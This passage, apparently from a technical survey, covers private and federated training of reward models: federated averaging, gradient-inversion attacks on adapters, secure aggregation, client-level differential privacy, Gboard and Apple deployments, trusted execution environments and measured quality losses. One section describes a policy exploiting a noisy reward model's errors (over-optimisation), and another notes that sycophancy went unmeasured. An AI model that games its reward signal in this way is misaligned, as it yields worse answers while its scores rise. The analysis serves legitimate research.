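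The router learns to recognise which client a question came from, which helps when one client's data covers diagrams and another's covers maps. This doesn't solve the tenant's problem, because if two people ask for the same letter but want different versions, the router receives the same text and can't determine whose reward model to use.

In the May 2026 version of Lu and colleagues' paper, the reward models stay with the clients. The February version uploaded them to the server and gave every client a copy, so a developer needs to know which version an implementation follows. When Lu and colleagues tried to identify training records from the scores returned in the May version, they did no better than chance. This is encouraging, but it tests only one attack and is not a formal guarantee.

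MoR seems better suited to a few hospitals than to thousands of phones. Clients have to stay online to score answers, the router needs a separate output for every client, and the tests used only two to four clients.

### Averaging first, then tuning on the device

A simpler approach is to let each client adjust the shared model, since the shared model alone will suit nobody. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. GPT-4o-mini wrote pairs of answers that differed either in level (elementary or PhD) or in humor (humorous or not). The 40 simulated clients belonged to four groups of ten, one for each combination of tastes. After joint training, each client tuned the reward model on its own records for ten steps.

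| Starting model | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after 10 steps | Average reward gap on wrongly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, federated averaging | 50.4% | 93.5% | −2.3 |
| One model, pooled data | 50.5% | 52.2% | −15.8 |
| One model per true group, pooled data | 92.2% | 91.5% | −12.4 |

The averaged model was no better than guessing until the clients tuned it, after which it outperformed even the models that used the true groups. Kim and colleagues attribute this to two effects of averaging. It strengthens the model's ability to tell an elementary answer from a PhD-level one, which all the clients need. It also cancels out the clients' opposing preferences, leaving small reward gaps that a few local steps can reverse.

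The comparison with pooled data is less impressive than it looks, because the pooled model was badly overfitted. It put half the test pairs in the wrong order, with an average gap of almost 16 on those pairs, which means a loss of nearly 8 per pair overall. A model that gave every answer the same reward would have a loss of 0.69. A developer could probably have got a better starting point by stopping training earlier. Kim's dissertation reports that the two approaches performed similarly when clients took one local step per round, and that averaging outperformed the other approach as the number of local steps grew. Kim concludes that clients need to adapt before the server averages, but overfitting could also explain the result if more local steps meant more training in total.

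The dissertation also used preferences from 34 real annotators in the TL;DR data. A single averaged model gave more accurate personal reward models than three, four or five clustered models did, both before and after local tuning. Wu and colleagues noted, however, that these annotators had coordinated their standards, which favours a single model.

The approach becomes less reliable when the groups are unequal. Kim and colleagues repeated the simulation with 30 clients who preferred elementary answers and 10 who preferred PhD-level ones. If everyone chooses consistently, the best shared reward gap is log(30/10), or about 1.1 in favour of elementary answers, so the minority starts further from where it needs to be. Adaptation slowed sharply. Their remedy, FedGD, finds the groups during training and then samples clients equally from each, which would bring the shared gap back to zero. Kim's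 dissertation had reported that a single model remained the best starting point even with unequal groups, so it is unclear how serious the problem is.

This is still the most promising approach for an assistant with many users. It needs no more traffic than ordinary averaging, and the personal part of the reward model never leaves the phone. FedGD gives up some of that privacy because it must reveal each client's group to the server. The personal model could choose among several of the assistant's answers, but Kim and colleagues measured only reward accuracy, not the quality of the chosen answers.

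### How close the tests come to real use

All the methods in the table ran on simulated clients made by splitting a dataset, and none gives a formal privacy guarantee.

| Method | What the server receives | Clients in the tests | Result compared with pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedBis and FedBiscuit | Selector updates; with FedBiscuit, also each client's losses | 53 annotators; 200 slices of Reddit data | Not in the main results |
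| PluralLLM | Predictor updates | Groups of survey respondents | Score about 4% higher, with more local training |
| User vectors | Updates and a summary of each user's taste | 10 to 100 slices of HH data | Not tested |
| MoR, May version | Router updates and reward scores | 2 to 4 types of question or task | Not tested |
| Averaging, then local tuning | Reward model updates | 34 annotators; 40 artificial clients | Much higher after tuning, against an overfitted model |

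The simulations' most optimistic assumption is how much data each person has. Kim and colleagues' artificial clients had about 1,200 training records each, and the 34 annotators had more than 4,000 on average. The tenant has five, all about the same letter. Ten steps of local tuning on those five could teach the reward model that she wants discretion, or only that she likes short letters, and her phone would have no other records to test which it had learned.

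## Adding formal guarantees to federated training

The update the tenant's phone sends depends on her letter. Secure aggregation can hide that update among other phones' updates, and differential privacy can limit how much the combined result reveals about her.

### What an update gives away

Suppose her phone trains a linear reward head on one record for one step. The weights move in the direction

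φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l),

where φ gives the features of an answer. If she had picked the other letter, they would have moved the opposite way, so a server that knows both answers can read off her choice.

An adapter can leak the text as well. When a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix, the gradient for one token is δ·hᵀ, where δ depends on the loss. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of h, which encodes the token and its context. The gradient for a whole letter is a sum of such products, which an attacker has to separate. That is harder for a LoRA adapter, because its gradient has only as many independent rows as the adapter's rank, which was 8 in FedBis, while a letter has hundreds of tokens.

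Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from updates. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from images to text. One early text attack infers the words from the gradient of the embedding layer, which has a separate row for each word. Adapter training is still vulnerable, even though it usually freezes that layer. In *MineGrad* (2026), a malicious server tampers with the language model and the adapter before sending them out, then recovers users' data from the LoRA gradients with high fidelity. The attack works even when the text has more tokens than the adapter's rank. *TIGER* (2026) adds that many earlier attacks required heavy computation or broke down under small numerical errors, so their failures may understate the risk.

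A reward model's update combines two answers and usually many training steps, which probably makes the exact training data harder to recover. But the tenant has only five records, so all 30 local steps of a FedBis round would train on the same hospital stay.

### Hiding one update in a sum

In secure aggregation, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones have the values 3, 5 and 4 for one parameter, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. If the secret numbers for the three pairs are 61, 27 and 48, the phones send 91, 92 and 29. Each value looks random by itself, but they add up to 212, which wraps around to 12, the correct sum. Real protocols must also handle phones that disconnect before the sum is complete.

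Secure aggregation still reveals the sum of the phones' updates to the server. If only one phone in the round trained on a letter about a psychiatric ward, the letter's contribution is still in that sum. The final model is also the same as it would have been without secure aggregation, so it can memorise just as much.

Secure aggregation protects clients least in small rounds. Wu and colleagues suggest it for FedBis but did not use it in their experiments, where each summarisation round had five clients. FedBiscuit divides those five among three selectors and averages each selector's updates separately, so at least one selector gets a single update or none. When a selector gets only one, the sum is that client's update, and secure aggregation would not hide it.

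A dishonest server can create the same situation in a large round. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage et al., 2024) describes Sybil attacks, in which the server simulates every phone except the target's phone and subtracts their known updates to recover the target's update.

### Clipping and noise for each client

Client-level differential privacy applies user-wise DP-SGD to federated averaging, replacing one averaged gradient with the update from a whole round of local training. Each phone clips its update (the new parameters minus the old ones) to a maximum length C. The server adds noise with standard deviation s·C to the sum of the clipped updates, divides by the number of clients, and tracks the total privacy loss over all rounds. The guarantee covers everything on one phone, including the text.

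With s = 7 and C = 1, the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 7 per coordinate, however many phones take part. Averaging over 1,000 clients reduces it to 0.007, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.0007. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 clients therefore reduces the length of the noise vector from 6.6 to 0.66 for an adapter with 0.9 million parameters, and from 0.32 to 0.03 for a reward head with 2,048 weights. By comparison, the average update can't be longer than 1.

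The tenfold gain is free only if the number of available phones also grows tenfold. Otherwise each phone has to take part more often. Google's papers track this cost with a measure called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), whose single parameter ρ adds up neatly over rounds. With independent noise, a phone that takes part k times has

ρ = k / (2s²), and ε is at most ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

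The table assumes a million phones, 1,000 rounds, an equal number of turns for every phone, and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Clients per round | Noise multiplier s | Noise on the average, per coordinate | Turns per phone | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.0007 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 0.007 | 10 | 0.31 |

A developer can therefore train with more clients per round to make the model more accurate, or raise s as well to strengthen the guarantee. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested the second option on Google's phone keyboard in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). The average has the same noise with 500 clients per round and s = 0.54 as with 6,500 clients and s = 7. On more than three language tasks, the larger rounds gave similar or slightly better accuracy.

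### Who adds the noise

If the server adds the noise, users have to trust it to do so and to ignore the updates it sees beforehand. Each phone could instead add the full amount of noise itself. The noise on the average of m phones' updates is then s·C/√m, which for 10,000 phones is 100 times as much as when the server adds it.

Distributed DP avoids most of that extra noise by having each phone add a share of the noise before secure aggregation. With m phones, each share has standard deviation s·C/√m, and their sum has standard deviation s·C. With s = 7 and 10,000 phones, the tenant's own share is only 0.07·C, far too little to protect her update if the server could see it alone. The total noise shrinks when phones drop out, and simulated phones may add none, so a Sybil attack would leave her with almost no protection.

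Eichner and colleagues also point out that the best noise methods are hard to use without a trusted server, because they need either carefully randomised selection of phones or a record of the noise from earlier rounds. This leaves distributed DP less accurate than central DP.

### Noise for phones that choose their own time

DP-SGD relies on random batches, but a server can't pick phones at random, because a phone usually trains only while it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Google therefore uses DP-FTRL (follow the regularised leader), which doesn't need random selection but limits how often each phone takes part. A timer on each phone enforces a gap of, say, three days between turns.

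The model after any round depends on the running total of all updates so far. Independent noise accumulates in that total, so DP-FTRL correlates the noise across rounds, which lets some of it cancel. Suppose training lasts two rounds and each phone takes part in only one. In the second round, the server adds fresh noise and subtracts half of the first round's noise. An observer can then obtain two noisy copies of a first-round update, one at full strength and one at half, so all the noise must be √(1 + ¼) ≈ 1.12 times as large to keep the same privacy guarantee. Even so, the noise in the final model is 1.25·s·C, compared with 1.41·s·C for independent noise.

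The savings grow with the number of rounds. Tree aggregation, the older version of DP-FTRL, adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The total after seven rounds is the sum of a block of four, a block of two and a single round, so it contains three pieces of noise instead of seven. In a run of 1,023 rounds, the total contains at most ten pieces. But each update appears in up to ten blocks, so each piece must be √10 times as large. If each phone takes part only once, as before, the final noise is 10·s·C, compared with 32·s·C for independent noise.

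Matrix factorisation replaces this fixed pattern with an optimised one. If the rows of X are the summed updates and S is the matrix that turns them into running totals, the server chooses a factorisation S = RQ and releases

R(QX + Z) = S(X + Q⁻¹Z),

where Z is independent noise, scaled to the effect that one phone can have on QX. If Q is the identity matrix, this is ordinary independent noise. A better Q makes later noise cancel earlier noise, as in the two-round example.

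The most accurate version, BandMF, requires a lot of memory and advance estimates of how many rounds the training will take and how long phones will wait between turns. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) offers an alternative called BLT, which tracks past noise in a few decaying buffers. On a Stack Overflow word-prediction task at ε = 2, accuracy was 22.5% with a favorable version of tree aggregation, 23.2% with BandMF and 23.1% with BLT. BandMF needed memory for 342 copies of the model, while BLT needed memory for two to five.

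### Google's keyboard

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the largest published deployment of these methods. Its first language model with a formal guarantee, which predicted the next word in Spanish, dates to February 2022 and had ρ = 0.81, which corresponds to ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ (*Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, 2023). *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that more than 30 models had guarantees by early 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The strongest guarantee required more than 12,000 phones per round, and each phone could take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

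McMahan and colleagues then compared BLT with the methods already in use. Accuracy hardly changed in any row of the table, which again uses δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Language | Estimated phones | Earlier method | ε, earlier method | ε, BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | Tree aggregation | 11.27 | 10.19 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | BandMF | 4.82 | 3.46 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | Tree aggregation | 9.29 | 3.93 |
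| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | BandMF | 1.32 | 1.25 |

People in Portugal get a much weaker privacy guarantee than people in Brazil, mainly because there are fewer of them. A reward model for a small language, or for a small group with its own tastes, would have the same problem.

Xu and colleagues found little loss of quality when private models replaced non-private neural networks. In live tests in US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the rate at which people picked a suggested word changed by between −0.39% and +0.19%. The models may have differed in other ways, such as pretraining on public text, so these tests don't isolate the effect of noise. The stated privacy guarantees don't account for a modest amount of hyperparameter tuning, and they rely on the server to add the noise. Only two of the models in the 2023 paper used secure aggregation, which made training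 noticeably slower.

Gboard shows that client-level DP works at scale, but word prediction is an easier problem than reward modelling. Every word a person types is already a training label, whereas a preference record requires someone to read two answers and choose one. Gboard's models also have only 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

### Apple's votes on synthetic text

In 2025, Apple described a different way to use phones, without training a model on them. Apple has a language model write many artificial emails and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its topic, language and length. It sends these embeddings to phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone compares them with a small sample of the owner's recent emails and picks the closest match. The phone adds noise when it reports its choice, so Apple learns which artificial emails are popular overall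 but not which one a given phone picked. Apple can then write variations on the popular ones and repeat the process.

Apple uses a similar method to find common requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji. The phones use a form of randomized response, and Apple says hundreds of people have to use a term before the company can discover it. Apple's description doesn't include a value for ε, so outsiders can't compare the guarantee with Google's.

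The votes could help a developer choose realistic prompts for preference training because they show what people write about, but they don't show which answer anyone liked. A phone could vote on its owner's choices in the same way, though Apple doesn't describe doing this.

### Has anyone deployed this for preferences?

As of October 2026, no company appears to have published an account of deploying a reward model trained on users' choices with federated learning and a formal privacy guarantee, though two Google systems come close.

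*Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes how Google improves Gboard's proofreading model. A language model writes artificial examples of errors and corrections. A second model, trained on the results of live tests and the scores of a small on-device language model, gives more weight to the examples that should help most in practice. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, explain that the small model learns from users' typing under DP. The live tests reflect what users like, but only as averages over many people, and the small model's guarantee doesn't by itself cover the tests.

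The other system analyses transcripts from Google's Recorder app. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) report in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that a language model with 4 billion parameters sorts the transcripts into topics on a protected server, which releases only noisy counts, with ε = 1 per user. The system can also have a language model rate the accuracy of the app's summaries. This is close to collecting feedback on answers, except that a model gives the ratings and the system outputs statistics.

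### What noise would do to federated preference methods

Research has the same gap. None of the federated preference methods described earlier, including those of Kim and colleagues, Koo and colleagues, and Jiang and Sarkar, appears to have been tested with calibrated noise, so there is no published figure for how much quality they would lose with it.

The existing benchmarks are too small to provide a formal guarantee. In the FedBis summarisation test, each of the 53 annotators would take part in about 47 of the 500 rounds. Matching Gboard's first guarantee, ρ = 0.81, with independent noise would require s ≈ 5.4. Averaged over only five clients, the noise on a 0.9-million-parameter adapter would be about 1,000 times as long as the longest possible average update. In the test with 200 clients, it would be about 370 times as long. Random selection and correlated noise would reduce these ratios,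 but probably not by a factor of 100.

The prospects look much better with a small reward head and many phones. Suppose a million phones hold comparisons, and the company trains a head with 2,048 weights for 150 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round and s = 7. No phone has to take part more than once, which gives ε ≈ 1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The noise in each round has a length of only 0.05, which suggests that noise would not be the main obstacle. Nobody has tested whether such a head would learn to rank answers well in 150 rounds. Cho and Sun train a head of this kind centrally, and their framework does not cover federated coordination.

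### What phones can manage

A bigger obstacle is that every phone has to hold a language model in memory and run it. Even Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest selector in the FedBis tests, is 77 times as large as Gboard's largest model in the 2023 paper. Xu and Zhang (2025) write that training large language models on phones strains current federated systems, which is why Google trains only small models there and uses them to steer synthetic data.

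Waiting until a phone is charging saves its battery but slows training and makes participation uneven over the day. Phones also drop out when their owners unplug them, so the server has to wait until enough others have finished. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes Google's experience of training on phones as "often possible but seldom easy". It adds that users and auditors have few ways to check what the server does with the updates.

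### Moving the training to protected servers

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) address both problems. A TEE is a part of a server that the hardware isolates from the server's operator, and outsiders can verify which program it is running. Training in Eichner and colleagues' design works roughly as follows.

1. The phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the computations allowed to use it.

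2. A key service, which itself runs in a TEE, releases the key only to programs that the policy allows.

3. Those programs process the data inside TEEs and keep all intermediate results encrypted.

4. The company receives only the final result, with DP noise already in it.

The system also has to count how often a program runs. Otherwise the company could repeat a computation with fresh noise each time and average out the noise. Sybil attacks become much less effective because the verified program adds enough noise to protect the tenant even if every other phone is fake.

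The server can also decide when to use each person's data, even if their phone is unavailable. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports that a system of this kind now trains Gboard models in production. It trains them faster and to higher accuracy than the earlier system did, with smaller privacy budgets that outsiders can verify.

Large models are harder to train inside a TEE because they need GPUs, which *Towards TEE-Certified DP* identifies as the practical obstacle. Its design keeps the speed of ordinary GPUs and produces evidence that the operator applied the noise correctly. A small reward head would need much less computing power. The Recorder system already runs a 4-billion-parameter model inside a TEE on ordinary processors, so a similar setup could probably calculate features for preference records and train the head on them.

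The tenant would have to accept that her letter leaves her phone, though in encrypted form. Her protection would then depend on the chip maker as well as the noise. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, processor flaws and side channels from their guarantees. A side channel is indirect evidence, such as the timing of an operation or the size of a message, and DP doesn't cover it if the noise is only in the final result. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found side channels in Google's own platform that an insider could have used to get around the DP guarantee.

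## How to read the reported losses of quality

No published figure exists for federated preference training, so a developer has to estimate the loss of quality from formal privacy using tests of centralized training. One of those tests found a loss of about one point, and another found a loss of thirteen. The papers use different scores and opponents, and several don't include a test of their own method without noise, so the size of the reported loss alone is weak evidence of which method preserves more quality.

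### What 50% means

Guessing gives a reward accuracy of 50%, but the meaning of a 50% judged win rate depends on what the policy is compared with. Zhang and colleagues compare the policy after preference training with the fine-tuned model it started from, so 50% means that preference training brought no improvement. Jiang and colleagues compare a private policy with one trained without privacy, so 50% means that privacy did not reduce quality. Gao and Yang compare their models' answers with the preferred answers in the test set, and even the model trained without privacy on the HH data won only 38.7% of the time. Cho and Sun score their policies by raw log-probabilities, which partly reflect answer length and what the reference policy already favoured.

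Models that lose similar amounts of reward accuracy can have different win rates. At ε = 0.5, the three small models that Jiang and colleagues trained lost between 5.1 and 5.6 points of reward accuracy. Against non-private DPO, Qwen2.5-3B won 48.7% of comparisons, almost a tie, while Pythia-2.8B won only 40.2%.

A fairer measure is the share of the improvement from training that survives privacy:

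gain kept = (private score − starting score) / (non-private score − starting score).

In Gao and Yang's experiments on OpenAssistant, Qwen-3-4B won 48.2% of comparisons before training, 54.9% after private training at ε = 4 and 59.4% after non-private training. Private training therefore scored 4.5 points lower than non-private training and kept 60% of its gain. For Llama-3-8B, the scores were 16.2%, 45.8% and 59.1%, so the loss was larger, at 13.3 points, even though private training kept 69% of the gain.

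### The published losses

The table compares each private method with the same method without privacy.

| Study and method | Unit | ε | Model | Score | Loss | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO | Label | 1 | Three models of about 3B | Reward accuracy | 1.2–2.7 points | 78–92% |
| Yulian Wu and colleagues, PPKL-RLHF | Label | 2 | Llama-3.2-1B | Judged win rate | Unknown | Unknown |
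| Teku and colleagues, PROPS | Label | 1 | Up to 1B | Win-tie rate against another private method | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues, AUP-RLHF | One user's labels | 8 | Gemma-2-2B | Win rate against the starting model | No figure given | Unknown |
| Cho and Sun, private reward head | Record | 1 | Gemma-2B features | Reward accuracy | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jiang and colleagues, DPO with DP-SGD | Record | 16 | Qwen2.5-3B | Reward accuracy | 9 points | 36% |
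| Gao and Yang, private training on real pairs | Record | 4 | Three models, 2B–8B | Judged win rate | 3.8–13.3 points | 60–86% |
| Gao and Yang, synthetic pairs | Record | 4 | Three models, 2B–8B | Judged win rate | 0.4–1.8 points | 89–99% |
| Fan Wu and colleagues, private RLHF | Record | 4 | GPT-2, three sizes | Average reward | 0.43–0.85 | 20–57% |

Even the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Gao and Yang's gains include supervised fine-tuning, while Fan Wu's include only PPO, the stage that lost the most quality. The synthetic pairs keep nearly all of their gain because most of it came from a public model's answers.

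The worst result at the weakest guarantee, 36% at ε = 16, is probably due more to the training settings than to privacy itself. Jiang and colleagues used the learning rate and the batch size of 64 from the original DPO paper without tuning them. If they trained all 3 billion parameters, as their memory figures suggest, even a noise multiplier of 0.3 would make the noise more than 250 times as long as the longest possible average clipped gradient. Changing the clipping length between 0.1 and 100 did not help, which is unsurprising because the noise grows with it.

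Raising ε doesn't always recover the lost quality. Gao and Yang's private training on real HH pairs scored 35.0% at ε = 0.5, 36.3% at ε = 1 and about 37% from ε = 2 to ε = 8, compared with 38.7% for training without privacy. Noise falls steeply over that range, so the remaining gap probably comes from clipping or poorly chosen settings.

The evidence is also narrow. All the models in the table have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tests use HH, Reddit summaries or OpenAssistant. Jiang and colleagues also trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, but didn't publish the larger models' reward accuracy without privacy. They say they can't rule out that these public data sets overlap with the instruction data of the models they started from. As with DPPrefSyn's generator, such an overlap could make the loss of quality from privacy look smaller than it is.

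### How scale reduces the loss

The quantity to watch is the noise-batch ratio, the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) predicts a model's loss from this ratio, the model's size and the number of training steps. The fit leaves out ε because the same ratio can correspond to many values of ε. As Google found with its keyboard, a developer can strengthen the privacy guarantee at about the same quality by raising the noise multiplier and the batch size together. This requires enough records to fill the larger batches without reusing any one person's too often.

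More users therefore help in a way that more computing alone can't. Gao and Yang's results are consistent with this. At ε = 2, the DPO stage kept about 52% of the gain it made without privacy on OpenAssistant, which has 14,167 training examples. It kept 81% on HH and 97% on the Reddit summaries, which are both several times larger. The tasks also differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference to data size.

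The largest published test of these scaling laws is VaultGemma, a Google language model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes training it from scratch with ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A document that appeared several times in the data counted as several sequences, so its protection is weaker. The run took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61. By my calculation, the noise in each step was 0.04 times as long as the longest possible average gradient, even with a billion parameters. The final loss was within 1% of the loss that the scaling laws predicted.

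The model was still much worse than a current non-private one.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given |
| ARC-E (easy science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma about five years behind non-private models. Some of that gap comes from Gemma 3's newer architecture and training recipe rather than from the noise added for privacy.

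These results apply only partly to reward models. Preference data sets are so much smaller that a single VaultGemma batch holds three times as many sequences as HH has training pairs. Each sequence also supplies about a thousand words or word fragments to predict, while a preference record supplies only one choice between two answers. Finally, the scaling laws predict the loss on held-out text, not what happens when a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes.

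A reward model is easier to train privately in another respect, because its head can start from features that a public model has already learned, whereas VaultGemma had to learn language from noisy gradients. With the same noise multiplier, a head with 2,048 weights needs about 740 records per batch to match VaultGemma's noise length. However, the reward model's smaller data set would make ε larger at that multiplier.

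It is less clear whether larger pretrained models reduce the loss. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO's reward accuracy rose from 59.4% with Qwen2.5-3B to 63.2% at 7 billion parameters and 65.6% at 14 billion, then levelled off at 65.2% at 32 billion. Without non-private runs at those sizes, nobody can tell whether the loss from privacy shrank or the models simply became better. Zhang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model clearly improved results at ε = 3, but less so at ε = 8. In Gao and Yang's tests, the largest model lost the most points.

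### The price of choosing the settings

Private training is sensitive to its settings, and every trial on the private records adds to the total ε. Twenty runs with Gaussian noise, each with ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, have a total ε of about 4.8 under the zCDP accounting used for Google's keyboard models. Keeping the total at 1 would take about 4.5 times as much noise in every run, including the one that produces the final model.

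A better approach is to keep the number of trials random and release only the winner. After each run, the developer stops with a fixed probability γ. If a public test set ranks the models, the probability of releasing a particular model y is

γ · P(y) / { [γ + (1 − γ) · P(better than y)] · [γ + (1 − γ) · P(y or better)] },

where each P refers to a single run. Under pure DP, changing one record changes each of the three probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε. The whole expression therefore changes by at most e^(3ε), and the search costs 3ε whether it takes five runs on average or five hundred. DP-SGD has δ above zero, so it needs a more careful version of this argument.

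A company can tune its settings on public comparisons, such as HH, and then train once on the private ones, so that the tuning adds nothing to ε. But the best settings for HH may suit the company's own users badly.

Published values of ε rarely include the privacy loss from tuning. Gao and Yang tried several numbers of dimensions, clusters and candidate answers, and several ways to divide the privacy budget, but their ε is for a single run. Sinha and colleagues tried seven learning rates for every configuration behind their scaling law, but their stated ε = 2 matches the settings of the final run. This omission is harmless in research on public data, but a company that followed the same procedure on private records would overstate its privacy guarantee.

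Too little tuning can make a private method look worse than it is, especially next to a non-private baseline whose settings other researchers have refined for years. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they searched too few settings to get the best results from their larger model at ε = 8.

### Rare preferences lose most

An average loss of two points can hide a much larger loss for a few people. Suppose 1% of records express the tenant's wish for discretion in letters about illness, and their clipped gradients all have length 1 and point the same way. These records contribute 0.01 to the average gradient, while a preference found in half the records would contribute 0.5 under the same assumptions. With a noise multiplier of 1 and batches of 64, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of about 0.016. In a single step, the contribution from the common preference is 32 times this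 standard deviation, and the contribution from the tenant's preference is smaller than it.

More steps and larger batches make both preferences easier to learn, but the common one stays fifty times stronger. Clipping can widen the difference because it shortens the gradients of badly predicted records the most, and those records are often the unusual ones. Cho and Sun's reward head can avoid this problem with clipping because its gradients have a known limit.

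Randomized response flips everyone's labels at the same rate, but the errors cancel less well in small groups because they have fewer labels. By the formula that Yulian Wu and colleagues use, a group with 10,000 labels has the equivalent of 600 true labels at ε = 0.5. A group with 500 labels has the equivalent of 30, which may be too few to learn anything specific to that group.

This effect also occurs outside language models. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. In one of their examples, a model that classified gender from photographs, private training widened the accuracy gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned faces.

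VaultGemma may show a similar pattern. If we subtract the score for guessing, it keeps about 80% of Gemma 3's score on social situations but only 28% on trivia, which depends on facts that may appear in few documents. However, it also keeps only 39% on HellaSwag, which needs no obscure facts, so the pattern isn't consistent.

As of October 2026, no published test appears to report reward accuracy by demographic group or by people's values after private preference training. The closest evidence is from Gao and Yang, who found that three clusters of preferences gave better synthetic data than one, and that more than three added little. They measured the average win rate, which a group making up 1% of users barely affects. A developer who already knows each annotator's group could run the missing test with little effort by comparing each group's accuracy with and without noise.

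### When a policy exploits a noisy reward

Whether a loss of two or three points of reward accuracy is negligible depends on the kind of error behind it and on how hard the developer optimises the policy.

Take the mildest case, in which the reward model's errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to an answer's true quality, which also follows a bell curve. If c is the correlation between rewards and true quality, then

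reward accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π,

and best-of-N selection achieves c times the improvement that a perfect judge would. An accuracy of 62.5% corresponds to c = 0.38, and 59.8% to c = 0.30. Those are Pythia's scores on HH without privacy and with PrivDPO at ε = 1. If a developer used those implied rewards to choose among answers, the loss of 2.7 points would cost about a fifth of the improvement, for any N. That is a real cost, but harder selection would still produce better answers.

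Rare but very large scoring errors are more dangerous. Suppose the reward model gives one answer in a thousand an absurdly high score although its quality is only average. Such an answer wins 1% of the time with 10 candidates but 63% of the time with 1,000, and most of the improvement then disappears. Yet these answers occur in only about 0.2% of random test pairs, so they lower reward accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. PPO can be worse still, because it changes the policy to produce more of whatever scores well. When the reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, this is called over-optimisation.

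Label noise makes over-optimisation more likely. In 2023, Coste and colleagues studied over-optimisation with a quarter of the preference labels flipped, the same share that randomized response flips at ε = 1.1. They reduced it by training several reward models and optimising a conservative combination of their scores. With randomized labels, a developer can do the same without weakening the privacy guarantee, because training extra models on the same reports is post-processing. With DP-SGD, each extra model uses more of the privacy budget.

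The clearest evidence that a private reward model can reduce quality is Zhang and colleagues' result at ε = 3, where preference training made the summaries worse. PPO ran without noise, so the noisy reward model is the most likely cause. In Cho and Sun's simulations, the policy built on their private reward model also did worse than private DPO when data were scarce and the KL penalty was weak, but it did better with 1,000 records.

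A stronger KL penalty is therefore the obvious precaution when the reward model is noisy. Yulian Wu and colleagues also lower uncertain rewards, and under local label privacy this reduction grows by the same factor as the error from randomized response (2.2 at ε = 1). They tested only this offline method, but they also analyse an online version that collects new private labels on the policy's current answers, so that the reward model's errors on those answers can be corrected.

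Jain (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, proposes using the privacy noise itself as the precaution against errors in the reward model. The method adds Gumbel noise to the reward of each candidate in best-of-N and returns the candidate with the highest total. With noise of scale b, the chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to exp(r/b). The KL-regularised solution reweights answers by the same factor, with β in place of b. Privacy requires a minimum amount of noise, but some noise is needed anyway because the reward model has errors. Jain proves that above a certain ε, the errors require more noise than privacy does, so privacy causes no further loss of quality.

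That threshold depends on how well the reference policy's answers cover the good ones, which nobody knows in advance. For this reason, Jain offers a second method that separates the two kinds of noise. More basically, noise added at selection time protects only one selection. If the reward model was trained without privacy, every answer the assistant gives uses the private records again, and 1,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each add up to ε = 10. The noise also has to match the largest effect that one record can have on a reward, and deep reward models have no useful limit on that effect. For an assistant that gives many answers, training the reward model privately once is more practical.

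### Refusals, flattery and false facts

No published study appears to have measured refusals, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests separately after private preference training. Jiang and colleagues asked their judge to consider both helpfulness and harmlessness on the HH data, but they report a single win rate, so a policy that became more helpful and less careful could score the same. Cho and Sun do test refusal, but with a single prompt that asks for a businessman's phone number.

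Research on VaultGemma gives a reason to run such tests. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma stated a higher share of false facts than every non-private Gemma model in the comparison, including Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large but was trained on the same data mixture. In some tests, VaultGemma was no more accurate than a model that had probably never seen the relevant texts. A private reward head would not cause this loss of facts in a policy model trained on public data. But it could fail to learn that people prefer true answers to confident ones, and a judge that doesn't check facts might miss the difference.

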